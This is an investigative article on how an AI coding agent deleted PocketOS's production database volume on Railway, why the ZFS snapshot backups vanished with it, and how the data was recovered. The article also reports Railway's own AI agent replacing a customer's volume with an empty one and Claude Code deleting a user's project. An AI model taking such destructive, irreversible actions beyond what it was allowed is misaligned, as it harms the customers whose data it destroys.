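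Railway invalidated every user session and token on 21 October 2026, after an attacker broke into its systems and obtained some customers' stored secrets (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, *Incident Report*, 2026). The attack was unrelated to PocketOS, and customers who replaced their tokens afterwards had the same types of token to choose from as before.

In November Railway made it easier to find forgotten tokens. Admins can now see every workspace token, who created it and when, and can revoke any of them, according to Railway's *Changelog #0315* (2026). The workspace's audit log also records when someone creates or revokes a token. The anonymous customer had asked for this kind of visibility around 2023. But the new list covers workspace tokens, and the token on Crane's machine was an account token.

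## Volume backups and why they disappeared with the volume

A token that can delete a database does less harm if it can't also delete the backups. PocketOS had volume backups on Railway, but they disappeared from its account along with the volume. Crane concluded that Railway "stores volume-level backups in the same volume". Railway has not published where it keeps them, but its documentation says it uses copy-on-write snapshots, which explains much of what happened.

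### How a copy-on-write snapshot works

A full backup copies all the data, while a snapshot records which blocks of data made up the disk at one moment. The file system (the software that organizes data on the disk) keeps those blocks as long as the snapshot exists. Railway's servers use a file system called ZFS. When a program changes a block, ZFS writes the new version elsewhere and leaves the old one in place while any snapshot refers to it, according to Sime's *Why ZFS Snapshots Use More Space Than Expected* (2026), a support article from the storage company Syneto.

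Suppose a 40 GB database overwrites 1 GB of its data every day, and the system takes a snapshot each morning and keeps the latest six.

1. On the first morning the snapshot copies nothing. The snapshot and the live volume share all 40 GB.
2. During the day the database overwrites 1 GB. ZFS writes the new blocks into free space. The live volume now uses the new blocks and the snapshot still uses the old ones, so the disk holds 41 GB.
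3. The second morning's snapshot also starts at no cost, and that day's changes leave another 1 GB of old blocks behind.
4. By the evening of the sixth day there are six snapshots and 6 GB of old blocks. The disk holds 46 GB.
5. On the seventh morning the system takes a new snapshot and deletes the oldest. That frees the 1 GB of old blocks that no other snapshot needs, and the day's changes use up about the same amount again.

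The extra space therefore stays at about 6 GB, compared with 240 GB for six full copies. The saving shrinks if the database changes faster, because every overwritten block stays on the disk until the last snapshot that uses it is deleted.

The snapshots take up little space because they share unchanged blocks with the live volume. If each day's changes hit a different part of the database, then on the sixth evening the first snapshot consists of 6 GB of old blocks and 34 GB that it shares with the live volume. Nobody could rebuild the database from the 6 GB alone. Snapshots "use no separate backing store", according to Oracle's *Overview of ZFS Snapshots*, and take their space from the same pool of disks as the original. If the pool fails, the live data and all six snapshots are lost.

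### What Railway offered in April 2026

Railway introduced volume backups in November 2024, judging by the changelog entries that an employee later cited in jone8293's forum thread *How do you back up Railway Volumes*. One question in the Q&A of Railway's announcement, *Volume Backups*, was how the feature would help a customer who deleted the volume, service or project. Railway began its answer with "It doesn't" and advised customers not to delete a volume if they didn't want to lose the data.

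Customers also could not download a backup or have Railway send it to outside storage. Railway told customers who wanted a copy outside Railway to run a separate program, such as a ready-made template that copies a PostgreSQL database to S3, Amazon's file storage service.

The current documentation, Railway's *Backups*, describes the backups as "incremental and Copy-on-Write". Customers can take them by hand or choose any combination of three schedules:

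| Schedule | How often | How long Railway keeps each backup |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Every 24 hours | 6 days |
| Weekly | Every 7 days | 27 days |
| Monthly | Every 30 days | 89 days |

Railway limits manual backups to half the volume's capacity. Read literally, this means the owner of a 40 GB database needs an 80 GB volume, or an exception from support, to make a manual backup. Customers can restore a backup only into the project and environment it came from. To restore one, Railway creates a new volume from the backup and mounts it in place of the old one. It keeps the old volume in the project, detached, so a customer who restores the wrong backup can go back to it.

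The backups also stayed in one region. In spring 2026, a customer, ceoworks-kamalkapur, wrote in *Backup for DR* that they wanted to keep copies in a second region in case of a disaster. Support replied that Railway could not copy backups between regions and had no plans to add this. The customer called the backup feature "half baked".

The sentence Crane quoted, "Wiping a volume deletes all backups," appears under "Caveats" at the end of the documentation page. He called it buried, which is fair, since a customer setting up a schedule in the dashboard would have had no reason to read that far. But the sentence is about wiping, which empties a volume without removing it, and the agent had deleted PocketOS's volume. The answer in the launch announcement was blunter and fits his case better.

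Wiping a Railway volume deletes its backups, probably because Railway destroys the volume and creates an empty one in its place, though it has not said so. Copy-on-write alone does not explain the deletion. If a program only erased every file on a ZFS volume, the snapshots would still hold the old blocks, and the customer could restore them.

### What `zfs destroy -r` does to snapshots

In ZFS, a snapshot is a child of the volume or file system it was taken from, and its name begins with its parent's name. A snapshot of `pool/home`, for example, might be called `pool/home@yesterday`. Normally, a snapshot cannot exist after its parent is deleted.

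An administrator removes a volume with the command `zfs destroy`. By default, the command "refuses to destroy a dataset that has active dependents", according to *zfs-destroy*, its OpenZFS reference page in the BSD System Manager's Manual. A volume with snapshots is such a dataset, so the plain command would stop with an error. Adding `-r` destroys the volume and all its children, including the snapshots. The manual advises "extreme care" with this option. The `-n` option does a trial run that deletes nothing and, combined with `-v`, lists what would be deleted.

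Railway's API required no confirmation before passing its instructions to a ZFS storage command, which also runs without confirmation. Oracle's *Solaris ZFS Administration Guide* cautions that "no confirmation prompt appears".

Railway uses the recursive form of `zfs destroy`. In his engineering post on deletion, Abdelwahab writes that the server holding a volume performs "the physical destruction using ZFS with a recursive destroy", and his simplified code includes the comment "Run zfs destroy -r". He describes the result as "backups stopped, deployments detached, bytes destroyed on disk".

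If volume backups are ordinary ZFS snapshots on the server that holds the volume, this command destroys them. Railway has not confirmed that they are, but the evidence is strong. The servers run ZFS, the backups are copy-on-write, and Railway's pricing explanation calls a customer's other backups "other snapshots". Whether the agent's call ended in this command is less certain, because Abdelwahab was describing what happens when the dashboard's 48 hours run out. But the same post also includes a branch for immediate deletion, and Railway would have little reason to end it with a different command.

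On this account, Crane's phrase "in the same volume" is slightly inaccurate, though the difference didn't matter for his purposes. The backups were on the same disks as the volume, and ZFS treated them as part of it, but they were not files inside it.

### Did the deletion destroy the backups or hide them?

Crane wrote on the Saturday that the backups had gone with the volume, but he had no way to look at the disk. Railway lists a volume's backups in a tab of the service the volume is attached to, so once the volume was gone, he would have seen no backups there, whether or not the data still existed.

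Railway gave a different account on the Tuesday, after the recovery. Abdelwahab wrote that the agent's call had triggered "a cascading delete on the model", and that this made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard. In this kind of software, a model is usually the database record for something such as a volume, and a cascading delete removes that record and every record that depends on it. Taken at face value, his statement means that Railway's system lost its list of PocketOS's backups, but the backups themselves may have stayed on the disk.

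If the call only removed records, an engineer could find the snapshots and reconnect them after a customer deleted a volume by mistake. If it destroyed the snapshots, recovery depended on Railway having another copy, such as its disaster backups.

Several things count against the milder version. Abdelwahab also says that Railway fixed the problem by "additionally delaying the delete on the backups themselves", which suggests that the backups had themselves been deleted immediately. In his earlier engineering post, he describes the steps in the opposite order, with the server destroying the data first and Railway cleaning up the records after the server reports success. If the agent's call followed that order, the data was already gone by the time the backups vanished from the dashboard. When antjanlaban deleted a volume with the same command eleven days earlier, a Railway employee called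 the loss permanent.

The main evidence on the other side is that PocketOS got its data back quickly. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) reproduces a statement to ABC News in which Cooper said that Railway keeps "both user backups as well as disaster backups". Hoodline (2026), citing ABC News, reported that engineers had used the off-site disaster backups, but Cooper's statement does not say which kind his team used.

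Abdelwahab's sentence about backups that "look unavailable" could be true whether the deletion destroyed the snapshots or only removed them from a list. It seems more likely that the deletion had destroyed them or was about to. Railway could settle the question by saying which copy it restored from and whether the ZFS command had run.

Railway has been reluctant to discuss how it stores and protects volume backups. In mid-2026, a customer, char-perc, asked in the thread *Backup security / reliability* where Railway stores them and whether they are protected against disk failure. Railway's support bot replied that the company does not disclose this. char-perc explained that clients want a technical account of how their data is protected. The pinned answer was that char-perc could upgrade to the enterprise plan to find out.

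### The three-month-old backup

PocketOS kept operating on Saturday with a three-month-old backup. Railway keeps each monthly backup for 89 days, so this might have been one of them, but Crane does not say where it came from.

That explanation has two problems. First, a monthly schedule would also have produced backups about one and two months old, and Crane would have used the newest. Second, a monthly volume backup should have disappeared with the rest. Crane restored the old copy while Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything, so the copy must have been somewhere the agent's command did not reach.

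It could have been an export that someone at PocketOS had saved elsewhere, perhaps before a risky change. It could also have been on another Railway volume, such as one left detached after an earlier restore, or in a test environment with its own copy of the data. An export seems most likely, but nothing Crane published rules out the other possibilities. He also doesn't say which backup schedules PocketOS had switched on or how many backups it lost.

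### Which failures the backups could survive

Crane wrote that a snapshot kept with the original protects against "zero failure modes that actually matter", among which he listed volume corruption, accidental deletion, malicious action and infrastructure failure. The table applies this to Railway's volume backups as they worked in April 2026, assuming they were ZFS snapshots on the same disks as the volumes.

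| Failure | Do the backups survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bad migration (a faulty change to the database's structure) | Yes, until they expire | The old blocks remain on the disk |
| Accidental wipe | No | Railway's documentation says wiping deletes them |
| Volume deletion through the API | Not in a form the customer could use | They vanished from PocketOS's account, and `zfs destroy -r` would destroy them |
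| Disk failure | Only if the pool has spare copies of its blocks | Snapshots share the volume's disks |
| Stolen token | No, if the token can delete volumes | The thief can send the same command as the agent |

Bad migrations matter a good deal. Developers change the structure of their databases all the time, and a mistake can empty a column or drop a table in seconds. The same goes for a bug that overwrites customers' records, or a command run against the wrong table. In all these cases the volume is intact and only its contents are wrong, and a snapshot from the night before is an excellent remedy. Railway uses the backups this way itself. It took a snapshot before applying a PostgreSQL security patch, as its support bot explained to dhconn, in *Backups tab restore control broken (React #421)*, in 2026. (The customer could see this snapshot but could not restore it without paying for the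 Pro plan.)

A snapshot can only restore what was on the disk when the system took it. *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* describes how mycal2 had an empty production database in June 2026 and two backups from late April that seemed to hold the data. Each attempt to restore one produced a new volume that never attached to the database and disappeared after about 20 minutes.

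Railway admitted to a bug in the restore process and assured the customer that the backups were intact. Five days later it reported that the data was already missing when the oldest backup was made, so every backup had accurately copied an empty database. Its engineers rebuilt most of the records from deleted data still on the disk. An employee later conceded that Railway had given the customer two contradictory answers. This volume still existed, so the recovery is poor evidence of what survives when Railway destroys a volume.

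Wiping a volume was still permanent after Railway changed its API. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help after replacing a PostgreSQL volume on 7 May. Support replied that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, but that if the customer had wiped it, there was "no path forward".

ZFS can store data redundantly across a pool of disks, so that a volume and its snapshots both survive if one or more disks fail. Railway has not said whether it does this. Redundancy within the pool would not help if the whole server or data centre were lost.

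Snapshots protect against some kinds of corruption, the first item on Crane's list, but not others. An earlier snapshot still has the good blocks if the database program writes bad data into its own files. But if the disk damages a block that the live volume and the snapshots share, they all have the same damage. In the worked example, 34 of the first snapshot's 40 GB are shared in this way.

Someone who steals an Admin's account token can delete the volume, and the backups with it. Someone who steals only the database password can delete every record but not the volume, so the snapshots would survive. Services on Railway commonly keep such passwords in their variables, which the attacker in October 2026 was reading. Cooper and colleagues put the number of affected workspaces at up to about 100,000, or 1.85 per cent of the total. They believe the attacker wanted credentials for AI services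 to sell on, but an attacker who wanted to destroy data could have used any database passwords they found to delete records.

Crane's claim is too strong. Railway's backups were useful against mistakes inside the database, which are probably more common than deleted volumes. He was right that they did not protect against losing the volume itself, and many customers would have assumed that they did.

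### Backups that do not depend on the volume

Google Cloud's NetApp Volumes service separates backups from snapshots. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes the backups as "copies of your volumes stored independently from the volume". They are kept in a backup vault, which can be in another region for some types of volume. A customer who deletes a volume can restore its data from a backup to a new volume.

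These backups are incremental too. The first one sends all the volume's data to the vault, and later ones send only what has changed. For the 40 GB database, six daily backups would take roughly 45 GB, with 40 GB for the first and 1 GB for each of the next five. The snapshots needed about 6 GB. The difference comes from storing a complete second copy of the data, which a provider that wants backups to be cheap and almost instant has an obvious reason to avoid.

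An agent with a token that had enough permissions could also delete the vault's backups, though it would need to send further commands. Google lets customers set a minimum retention period of 2 days to 15 years, during which not even an administrator can delete a backup. Customers can later lengthen the period but not shorten it. This protection is optional, and customers pay for the backups until the period ends.

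Other providers' backup policies vary. Akamai stores backups of its virtual servers on separate hardware in the same data centre, according to its *Backups FAQ*. That protects against a failed disk but not a fire. The service doesn't cover attached storage volumes, which Akamai suggests customers clone or back up another way. PocketOS might also have lost its automatic backups at AWS, which by default deletes them along with the database.

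The usual rule for backups, called 3-2-1, is to keep three copies of the data, on two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different place. A snapshot in the same pool adds neither a second kind of storage nor a second place. Institutions that run ZFS themselves often treat snapshots and backups as separate services. C&CZ, the computing department of Radboud University's science faculty, takes snapshots so that users can retrieve deleted files, and backs up each volume to other storage for disaster recovery, according to its *ZFS Volumes*.

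ZFS has built-in commands, `zfs send` and `zfs receive`, for transferring snapshots to another system, as Klara Systems, a company that specialises in ZFS, explains in its introduction to replication. The copy on the second system does not depend on the first. Railway could therefore use ZFS without keeping customers' backups beside the original volumes.

### A customer's question in 2025

Long before PocketOS lost its database, at least one Railway customer worried that wiping a volume would also delete its backups. In about September 2025, tlonny wrote in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* about often wiping volumes in a test environment and fearing a scenario where "I accidentally wipe prod only to discover backups are gone too". Another user replied that protecting the PostgreSQL (PG) backups seemed impossible and that they had run into the same problem.

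The customer asked Railway's staff for a workaround, such as copying the volume to a second volume every 24 hours. The reply was to use a template for off-site backups, similar to Railway's advice when it launched the feature. The thread was eventually closed. One later commenter argued that Railway's interface made it so easy to delete a production database that nobody should keep one there.

The advice was sound. A template of this kind runs `pg_dump`, the standard PostgreSQL export program, on a schedule and sends the export to another company's storage, where it survives the loss of the volume or the whole Railway account. To protect the export from an agent searching the same laptop, the key to that storage must be kept elsewhere or must not permit deletion.

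But this left each customer to discover the gap and fill it. After the incident, users gave document8n the same advice in the Railway forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*. document8n objected to having to "setup and monitor an additional backend provider to backup my backend provider" and considered keeping the copies in a storage bucket within the same Railway project instead. That would protect the copies if a volume were lost, but an account token like the one in Crane's file could also give access to the bucket.

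## How the data was recovered

PocketOS had only an old backup of its own, so it depended on Railway for a complete copy of anything more recent. Railway took about two days to recover the data, though the restore itself seems to have taken very little of that time.

### Two days without an answer

Crane had raised the alarm by tagging Cooper and Abdelwahab on X. Railway asks customers to report problems through its Help Station or Slack instead, according to the *Incident Management* page of its documentation. Crane's case was also in the support system, but Cooper later told the news site Decrypt that a support engineer had thought someone was already handling it, so the ticket lapsed for more than a day.

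In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, thirty hours after the deletion, Crane guessed at why Railway would not tell him whether it could recover the data. Either the answer was no and the company was working out how to tell him, or it had no way to recover a deleted volume and was "scrambling to construct one". If Cooper's account is right, Railway had not answered because nobody had picked up the case.

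That account comes only from Railway, and customers would probably forgive a dropped ticket more easily than a missing recovery procedure. But a dropped ticket is still embarrassing to admit, and the account fits with how quickly the restore went once Cooper got involved.

Crane also complained that Cooper had not responded publicly, although he quotes Cooper's reply on X earlier in the same post. He presumably meant that Cooper had said nothing since. Crane was much warmer after the recovery. Leib reports him saying that Cooper had stepped in "the moment he found out". Cooper had known about the deletion since Friday, so he probably found out on Sunday that the data was still missing.

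### The restore

Crane and Cooper both said the restore took 30 minutes once they were in contact, but according to another published account it took up to an hour. Railway may have recovered the data some time before PocketOS was running on it, which could explain the difference. Neither man has described the steps involved in the restore.

A 30-minute restore suggests that engineers copied the data from an intact backup. Rebuilding a database from deleted blocks is much slower. When Railway did that for mycal2 in the summer, mycal2 complained that the ticket had "taken weeks" and considered the data effectively lost. However, the 30 minutes would not include any work Railway did before Cooper and Crane were in contact.

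Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS was "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware described the data as restored "apparently in full". If both accounts are literally true, Railway either had a copy from just before the deletion or recovered the volume itself, because a copy from the previous night would have lacked Friday's bookings.

PocketOS would also have had to merge the recovered data with the three-month-old copy. The rental firms had been working in that copy since Saturday, so the recovered data would not have included any new bookings they entered there. Neither side has said how PocketOS merged the two, or whether any data was still missing afterwards.

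### What Railway has disclosed about disaster backups

Abdelwahab describes the disaster backups as protection against events such as hardware failure. He doesn't mention mistaken deletions, though his list ends in "etc."

Railway has left out most of what a customer would need to know before relying on them:

- How often it makes them. If it copies a volume once a day, a restore could lose up to a day of bookings.
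- How long it keeps them. If each new copy replaces the last, customers have to notice a mistake before the next copy runs.
- Who can ask for a restore, and how.
- Whether PocketOS's data came from one, and how old the restored copy was.

In December 2026, Railway's documentation on backups still gave schedules and retention periods only for volume backups and did not mention disaster backups. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide whose sample file name dates from late July 2026, warns that if a customer deletes a project or volume, "only the offsite logical dumps survive this", meaning exports that the customer has made. In effect, Railway advises customers to plan as if it had no disaster backups.

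This advice is safe, but it does not meet one of Crane's demands, that providers publish recovery SLAs (service-level agreements) committing them to a standard of recovery after a loss. Railway does not appear to have published one. In its guide, Railway recommends that customers practise a restore and record how long it took and how old the restored data was, but it has given neither figure for its own disaster backups.

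### Customers who heard that no copy existed

Before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway employee had told a customer that the company kept no such copies. The customer, grygoriiperkhun9075 (2026), had lost files after a subscription lapsed in March and posted *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing (dab15672-ba39-4628-9ee4-9b3258156be3)*. The employee mentioned the 48-hour window for deleted volumes and added, "we do not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes."

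On 13 April, antjanlaban lost a volume through the API, and a Railway employee called the loss permanent. The next day, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026) asked in *Volume accidentally overwritten* for an infrastructure-level copy of a database holding three months of production data. Railway's support bot answered that Railway had no snapshots beyond those that customers configure. Two weeks later, Abdelwahab wrote that every customer had an off-site backup.

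An employee gave a similar answer in August. In *CRITICAL DATA LOSS*, onepenguinstudio (2026) reported that a file of replies to wedding invitations was empty after an outage in Railway's US West region. The customer blamed the outage, but the employee said that the outage had been network congestion and that the file had last changed about two hours before it began. The employee added that Railway had checked the server that stored the volume and found no snapshots, "so there's no earlier copy to restore from".

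The employee ruled out any earlier copy, although checking that server would not have found one stored off-site. The customer was on the free plan, which might explain the lack of a copy, but Abdelwahab had made no exception for free plans. Alternatively, a disaster backup may hold only the latest state of each volume, in which case it would have contained the same empty file.

More likely, Railway keeps these backups to recover from its own failures, and its support staff either don't know about them or aren't allowed to offer them to individual customers. That would explain most of the answers, but not why Railway could restore PocketOS's data.

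### Requests after the recovery

Some customers who lost data in the following weeks had read about PocketOS and expected the same help. One was docrocket-mad, who ran a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada and wrote in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that the command had just deleted the business's bookings, customer list and financial records. `DROP SCHEMA` removes a named group of tables from a PostgreSQL database, and `CASCADE` also deletes everything that depends on them.

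The customer wrote to Railway 20 minutes later. Railway first replied that it could do nothing without backups that the customer had set up. docrocket-mad then cited Abdelwahab's post and asked for "the same disaster-snapshot check". The customer thought the post said that Railway had used disaster backups to rescue PocketOS, and that PocketOS had configured no backups of its own. The post says neither, though a reader could easily get that impression.

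The next reply, now pinned as the solution, called the two cases "very different scenarios". PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume through Railway's API, which was "an infrastructure level event". In the other case, the volume was intact and PostgreSQL had carried out a valid command, and Railway could not "rollback individual queries". The reply said "a snapshot" had saved PocketOS, but not whether this was a volume backup or a disaster backup.

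It isn't clear whether an employee wrote this. Railway had opened the thread to its community with a $20 bounty, and the post refers to Railway in the third person, which suggests that the author was another customer. But a user called brody, who appears to be on Railway's staff, marked the thread as solved. When sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether Railway would fix the problem that PocketOS had exposed, brody answered, "We did, two-day grace period."

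By September, Railway itself was distinguishing between data lost in the database and data lost in storage. In *Volume data loss*, pernorrgren reported that the main tables in a database were suddenly empty. Railway's bot replied that the volume was healthy and that the loss had probably happened "at the database layer rather than at the storage layer", so Railway could not recover the data.

docrocket-mad accepted the explanation and tried to rebuild the records from PostgreSQL's write-ahead log, in which the database records changes before applying them to its tables. The customer also told Railway that its post about PocketOS had "arguably created the impression that Railway protects against more than it does". That seems fair.

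The 48-hour delay put customers who deleted a whole volume in a much better position. In *Postgres DB Recovery*, shawn-gay (2026) reported deleting the wrong PostgreSQL volume on 5 May and asked for help within minutes. Railway's bot pointed to a restoration link in the customer's email, and support gave muckenhammer-create the same advice. Neither customer needed a disaster backup unless they had wiped the volume or missed the deadline.

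### Does the distinction hold up?

The distinction between infrastructure and database commands makes sense for delayed deletion. Railway's own server receives a volumeDelete request, so it can wait 48 hours before acting on it. A `DROP SCHEMA` command goes straight to the customer's PostgreSQL program, so Railway can't delay it.

The distinction between dropping a schema and deleting a volume matters less for backups. Suppose Railway copies a volume off site at three each morning, and the customer drops a schema at nine. The copy still holds every table, just as it would if the customer had deleted the whole volume. Railway could restore the copy to a new volume without rolling back a query, and the customer could move the missing tables across.

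If Railway keeps only one copy, the following night's run would replace the good version with one that lacks the tables. When a volume is deleted, there is nothing left to copy, so its last good version might survive longer. But docrocket-mad had asked for help within 20 minutes. Railway has not disclosed how often it makes the copies or how long it keeps them, so it is unclear whether it could have helped.

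Railway's support also used a different rule, based on who had caused the loss. In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, bushmasterhtps (2026) describes losing about nine months of records in early May. Prisma is a tool for managing a database's structure, and one of its commands needs a scratch database it can empty. The customer had apparently given the command the address of the production database. Railway replied, "We don't offer data restoration for user-initiated actions like this."

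The customer then asked for any internal snapshots, leftover data or logs. Support answered that "none of those would be made available for user-initiated deletions", and that Railway had no query records to share because the database was unmanaged. The customer took this to mean that Railway had no recoverable data, but support had only said that it would not provide any.

yura250292 (2026), in *Production Data Loss — Postgres database wiped (caring-cat)*, made the same mistake with Prisma on 22 May and got the same refusal. This customer had also asked Railway to search the disk for deleted data that nothing had yet overwritten. Railway's engineers did just that for mycal2, whose case involved a bug in Railway's own restore process, so they were evidently able to do it when the company chose to. The threads kept coming: *data loss on production Postgres, need PITR / volume snapshot restore*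 (2026) reports another Prisma accident on 8 August.

The deletion came from PocketOS's side and used its own token. If support had applied the rule about user-initiated actions, it would have given Crane the same answer it gave other customers.

A better reason to treat PocketOS differently was that Railway had told customers deleted volumes wouldn't vanish instantly, but its API had deleted this one at once. Railway therefore bore some responsibility for the loss, as it did not when someone gave Prisma the wrong address. But antjanlaban could have made the same argument eleven days earlier, and Railway has not explained why it recovered PocketOS's data and not antjanlaban's. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published five days after the company recovered PocketOS's data, still described the old API deletions as having "no recovery path".

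### Why it took two days

The delay was mainly organisational. Once Cooper was involved, the restore took 30 minutes to an hour, or one to two per cent of the time since the deletion. A hard technical problem could have delayed Railway before then, but neither side has described one, and Cooper blamed the lapsed ticket.

Even without the lapse, Crane might not have got his data back sooner. Support usually refused requests like his, and an engineer who picked up the ticket promptly on Friday could have sent the same reply that antjanlaban received. Recovering the data required someone with the authority to make an exception, and Railway had published no way to ask for one. Crane reached Cooper after writing a post that went on to get millions of views. It is impossible to know whether the publicity led to the recovery, but most customers can't count on getting that much attention.

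Railway also had few staff, with roughly 86,000 users for each employee, and some of its forum moderators were volunteers. Cooper told Latent Space that he did not want to "throw bodies at problems" and preferred to build systems. Automated systems can answer many routine questions but are less suited to detecting when two people each think the other is handling an emergency.

A month later, another urgent case stalled, this time after a failure that was clearly Railway's. An outage on 19 May left a customer's database unable to start because its write-ahead log was corrupt (siriuswitje, 2026, *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*). While the customer was trying to fix it, Railway's AI agent reportedly replaced the original volume with an empty one. A Railway employee escalated the case, but the customer then waited for days without an update.

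The customer was eventually told that the data was still on the original volume, and was advised to make a manual backup and then run a repair command. The customer's plan did not include manual backups, and the command failed because it had to run under a different system user. Railway had not offered to restore a disaster backup.

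## What Railway changed and what stayed the same

PocketOS got its data back because Railway made an exception. Railway's first change after the deletion let customers reverse the same mistake themselves. By the time Abdelwahab published his post, a few days after the deletion, a call to volumeDelete scheduled the volume's destruction for 48 hours later, as the dashboard already did, instead of destroying it immediately. Railway also delayed the deletion of the volume's backups.

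Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) presented the change to customers on 1 May with the line "One `curl` shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". Abdelwahab went further and wrote that the problem could not recur because "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours". This seems nearly right for volumes, but the older code raises a doubt. It deleted a volume immediately if the request had no user, and a workspace token authenticates as a workspace, not a person. Abdelwahab's wording implies that Railway closed this gap too, but the company has not published the revised code.

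### The PocketOS call under the new rules

Crane said the deletion happened on Friday afternoon. Suppose the delay had already been in place and the agent had sent the same command at 3 p.m. that day.

- Friday, 3 p.m. The server records a deletion time of 3 p.m. on Sunday and emails a restoration link to the workspace's admins. The agent learns none of this. The API returns only `true`, according to meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a customer's report from August 2026, so the agent would probably carry on as if the volume had gone.
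- Friday, 3.10 p.m. Crane, who in reality was already writing to Cooper by now, opens the email and follows the link. This cancels the deletion, and he doesn't need anyone at Railway to help.
- Saturday, 9 a.m. If Crane has missed the email, he may hear from rental firms that cannot find their bookings. He has 30 hours left.
- Saturday, 9 p.m. This is roughly when Crane published his post. He has 18 hours left.
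- Sunday, 3 p.m. If nobody has used the link, the server destroys the volume.

The rental firms might not have noticed anything on Saturday. In the workflow that Abdelwahab described before the incident, the server detaches a volume from its service only after the 48 hours, which suggests the database could keep running until then. That would spare customers an outage, but the email would be the only warning. In July, however, Railway's support bot told a customer that a volume awaiting deletion is "effectively frozen".

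That customer lost data despite the delay. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), the customer describes deleting a development database's volume by mistake, then trying to recover it by attaching it to another service. Railway's command-line tool reported success and displayed the deletion deadline, but the customer still couldn't access the files. The bot later said that only the emailed link would have worked.

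The link is hard to find for anyone who misses the email. Railway's dashboard shows each volume on its service's card, so a volume without a service doesn't appear there. meirelon pointed out that the owner of such a volume cannot see or cancel the pending deletion in the dashboard.

In April, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a project belonging to thwu1 (2026), who reports receiving no email that the volumes were due for deletion. But this happened two weeks before the PocketOS deletion. If the agent used the API, Railway would have deleted the volumes immediately and had no reason to email a link.

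Railway has published no way for a customer to recover a volume after the deadline. In an older forum thread, *Deleted data*, the user willykleitinho had missed the deadline for two volumes by a day, and a reply called the deadline "a hard cutoff". Railway has not said how long it delays the deletion of backups. If it deletes them at the same time as the volume, a customer who misses the deadline loses both.

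### Evidence that Railway enforces the delay

The best evidence comes from customers who wanted to delete their volumes. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, alfer-svg (2026) tried to remove a leftover volume of about 199 MB through the API, the command-line tool and the dashboard, where a dialog required typing the volume's name. alfer-svg also attached the volume to a throwaway service and deleted that service. Every method reported success, but the volume remained each time.

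Railway's bot replied that one of the attempts had worked and that the volume would disappear at about 16:35 UTC on 18 August. It said the window "cannot be shortened", even by staff. The customer's own attempts support the bot's account, which would be weak evidence on its own because the bot has given customers wrong information about other features.

meirelon ran a similar set of tests that month, checked the result against the API each time, and got the same answer from Railway. These customers did by hand what an agent might do when a deletion seems to have failed, and repeating the command did not get around the delay. The tests don't show whether someone inside Railway could. Abdelwahab's simplified code lets a signal "cancel or override" the wait. Repeating the request for a delayed deletion leaves the wait in place, but a signal with some other action, apart from a cancellation,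 would make the workflow delete the volume early. Customers don't appear to have a way to send one.

meirelon accepted the explanation but suggested that the API should say the volume was queued for deletion. Such a message would also help an agent. One that has just deleted the wrong volume could tell its user that there are two days in which to restore it, but only if the API tells it so.

The delay can inconvenience people who delete volumes on purpose. In May, a customer on the free plan could not redeploy an application because the old volume, still waiting for deletion, counted towards the plan's limits (*Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*). This is a minor problem compared with losing a production database, but a script that replaces volumes automatically could also run into it.

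### Deletions outside the 48-hour rule

Wiping a volume is the clearest gap in protection. In December 2026 Railway still warned in its documentation that a wipe deletes all backups, and its support team told muckenhammer-create that the 48-hour window does not cover a wipe. A person or agent who wipes a volume therefore has less protection than one who deletes it.

It is unclear whether deleting an environment triggers the delay. Abdelwahab's post and the May changelog promise it for volumes but don't mention deleting an environment. Projects have had the delay since 2025. Railway has a reason to treat environments differently, because many teams create and delete temporary ones every day and would not want each database kept for two more days. Until Railway says otherwise, it is safer to assume that deleting an environment is final.

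A service's volume usually remains after the service is deleted. When meirelon moved a database to another region and deleted the old service, the volume was detached but kept, and Railway still billed about two cents a month for it. The free-plan customer found that their volume had been queued for deletion instead. In both cases, the data was not erased immediately.

When a customer restores a backup, the volume it replaces also survives, but Railway's documents are inconsistent about what happens to backups newer than the restored one. According to the December documentation, they stay on the old volume, but according to the PostgreSQL guide, a restore removes them. The reference for `railway postgres`, a newer set of database commands, contains a third version, in which restoring a volume backup "overwrites the selected database's data". Customers would do well to export their current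 data before restoring a backup.

Customers can also delete individual backups, and Railway has not said whether it delays those deletions. If an agent deleted the backups and then the volume, the owner would still have 48 hours to restore the volume. If the agent instead dropped the tables with a database command after deleting the backups, the delay would not help, because the volume itself would not have been deleted.

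### Point-in-time recovery

Railway addresses that kind of loss with point-in-time recovery (PITR), which restores a database to any chosen moment. Around the end of April, Railway said in *Point-in-Time Recovery for PostgreSQL* that it was planning the feature with a seven-day window. PITR appeared in Railway's changelog on 15 May, and by December the window for PostgreSQL was about four weeks.

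Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* sets out how it works. Suppose a customer runs a faulty migration at 14:07 on a Wednesday.

1. Some time earlier, the customer has switched PITR on. Railway created a storage bucket called Postgres-PITR, gave the database the bucket's credentials and redeployed it.
2. PostgreSQL divides its write-ahead log into files called segments. A program called pgBackRest uploads each finished segment to the bucket. Railway's settings make PostgreSQL finish a segment at least once a minute while there are changes to record, so the bucket is normally only a minute or so behind.
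3. pgBackRest also makes base backups. It copies the whole database once a week, say on Sunday at 03:00, and every day it copies what has changed since that full copy. It keeps the last four full copies, which is where the four weeks come from.
4. On Wednesday afternoon the customer picks 14:06 in the dashboard. Railway creates a second database service with an empty volume.
5. The new service loads Sunday's full copy and Wednesday morning's changes. It then replays eleven hours of the log and stops at 14:06, a minute before the migration.
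6. The original database has been running all along. The customer can switch the application to the new one, or copy the damaged rows back.

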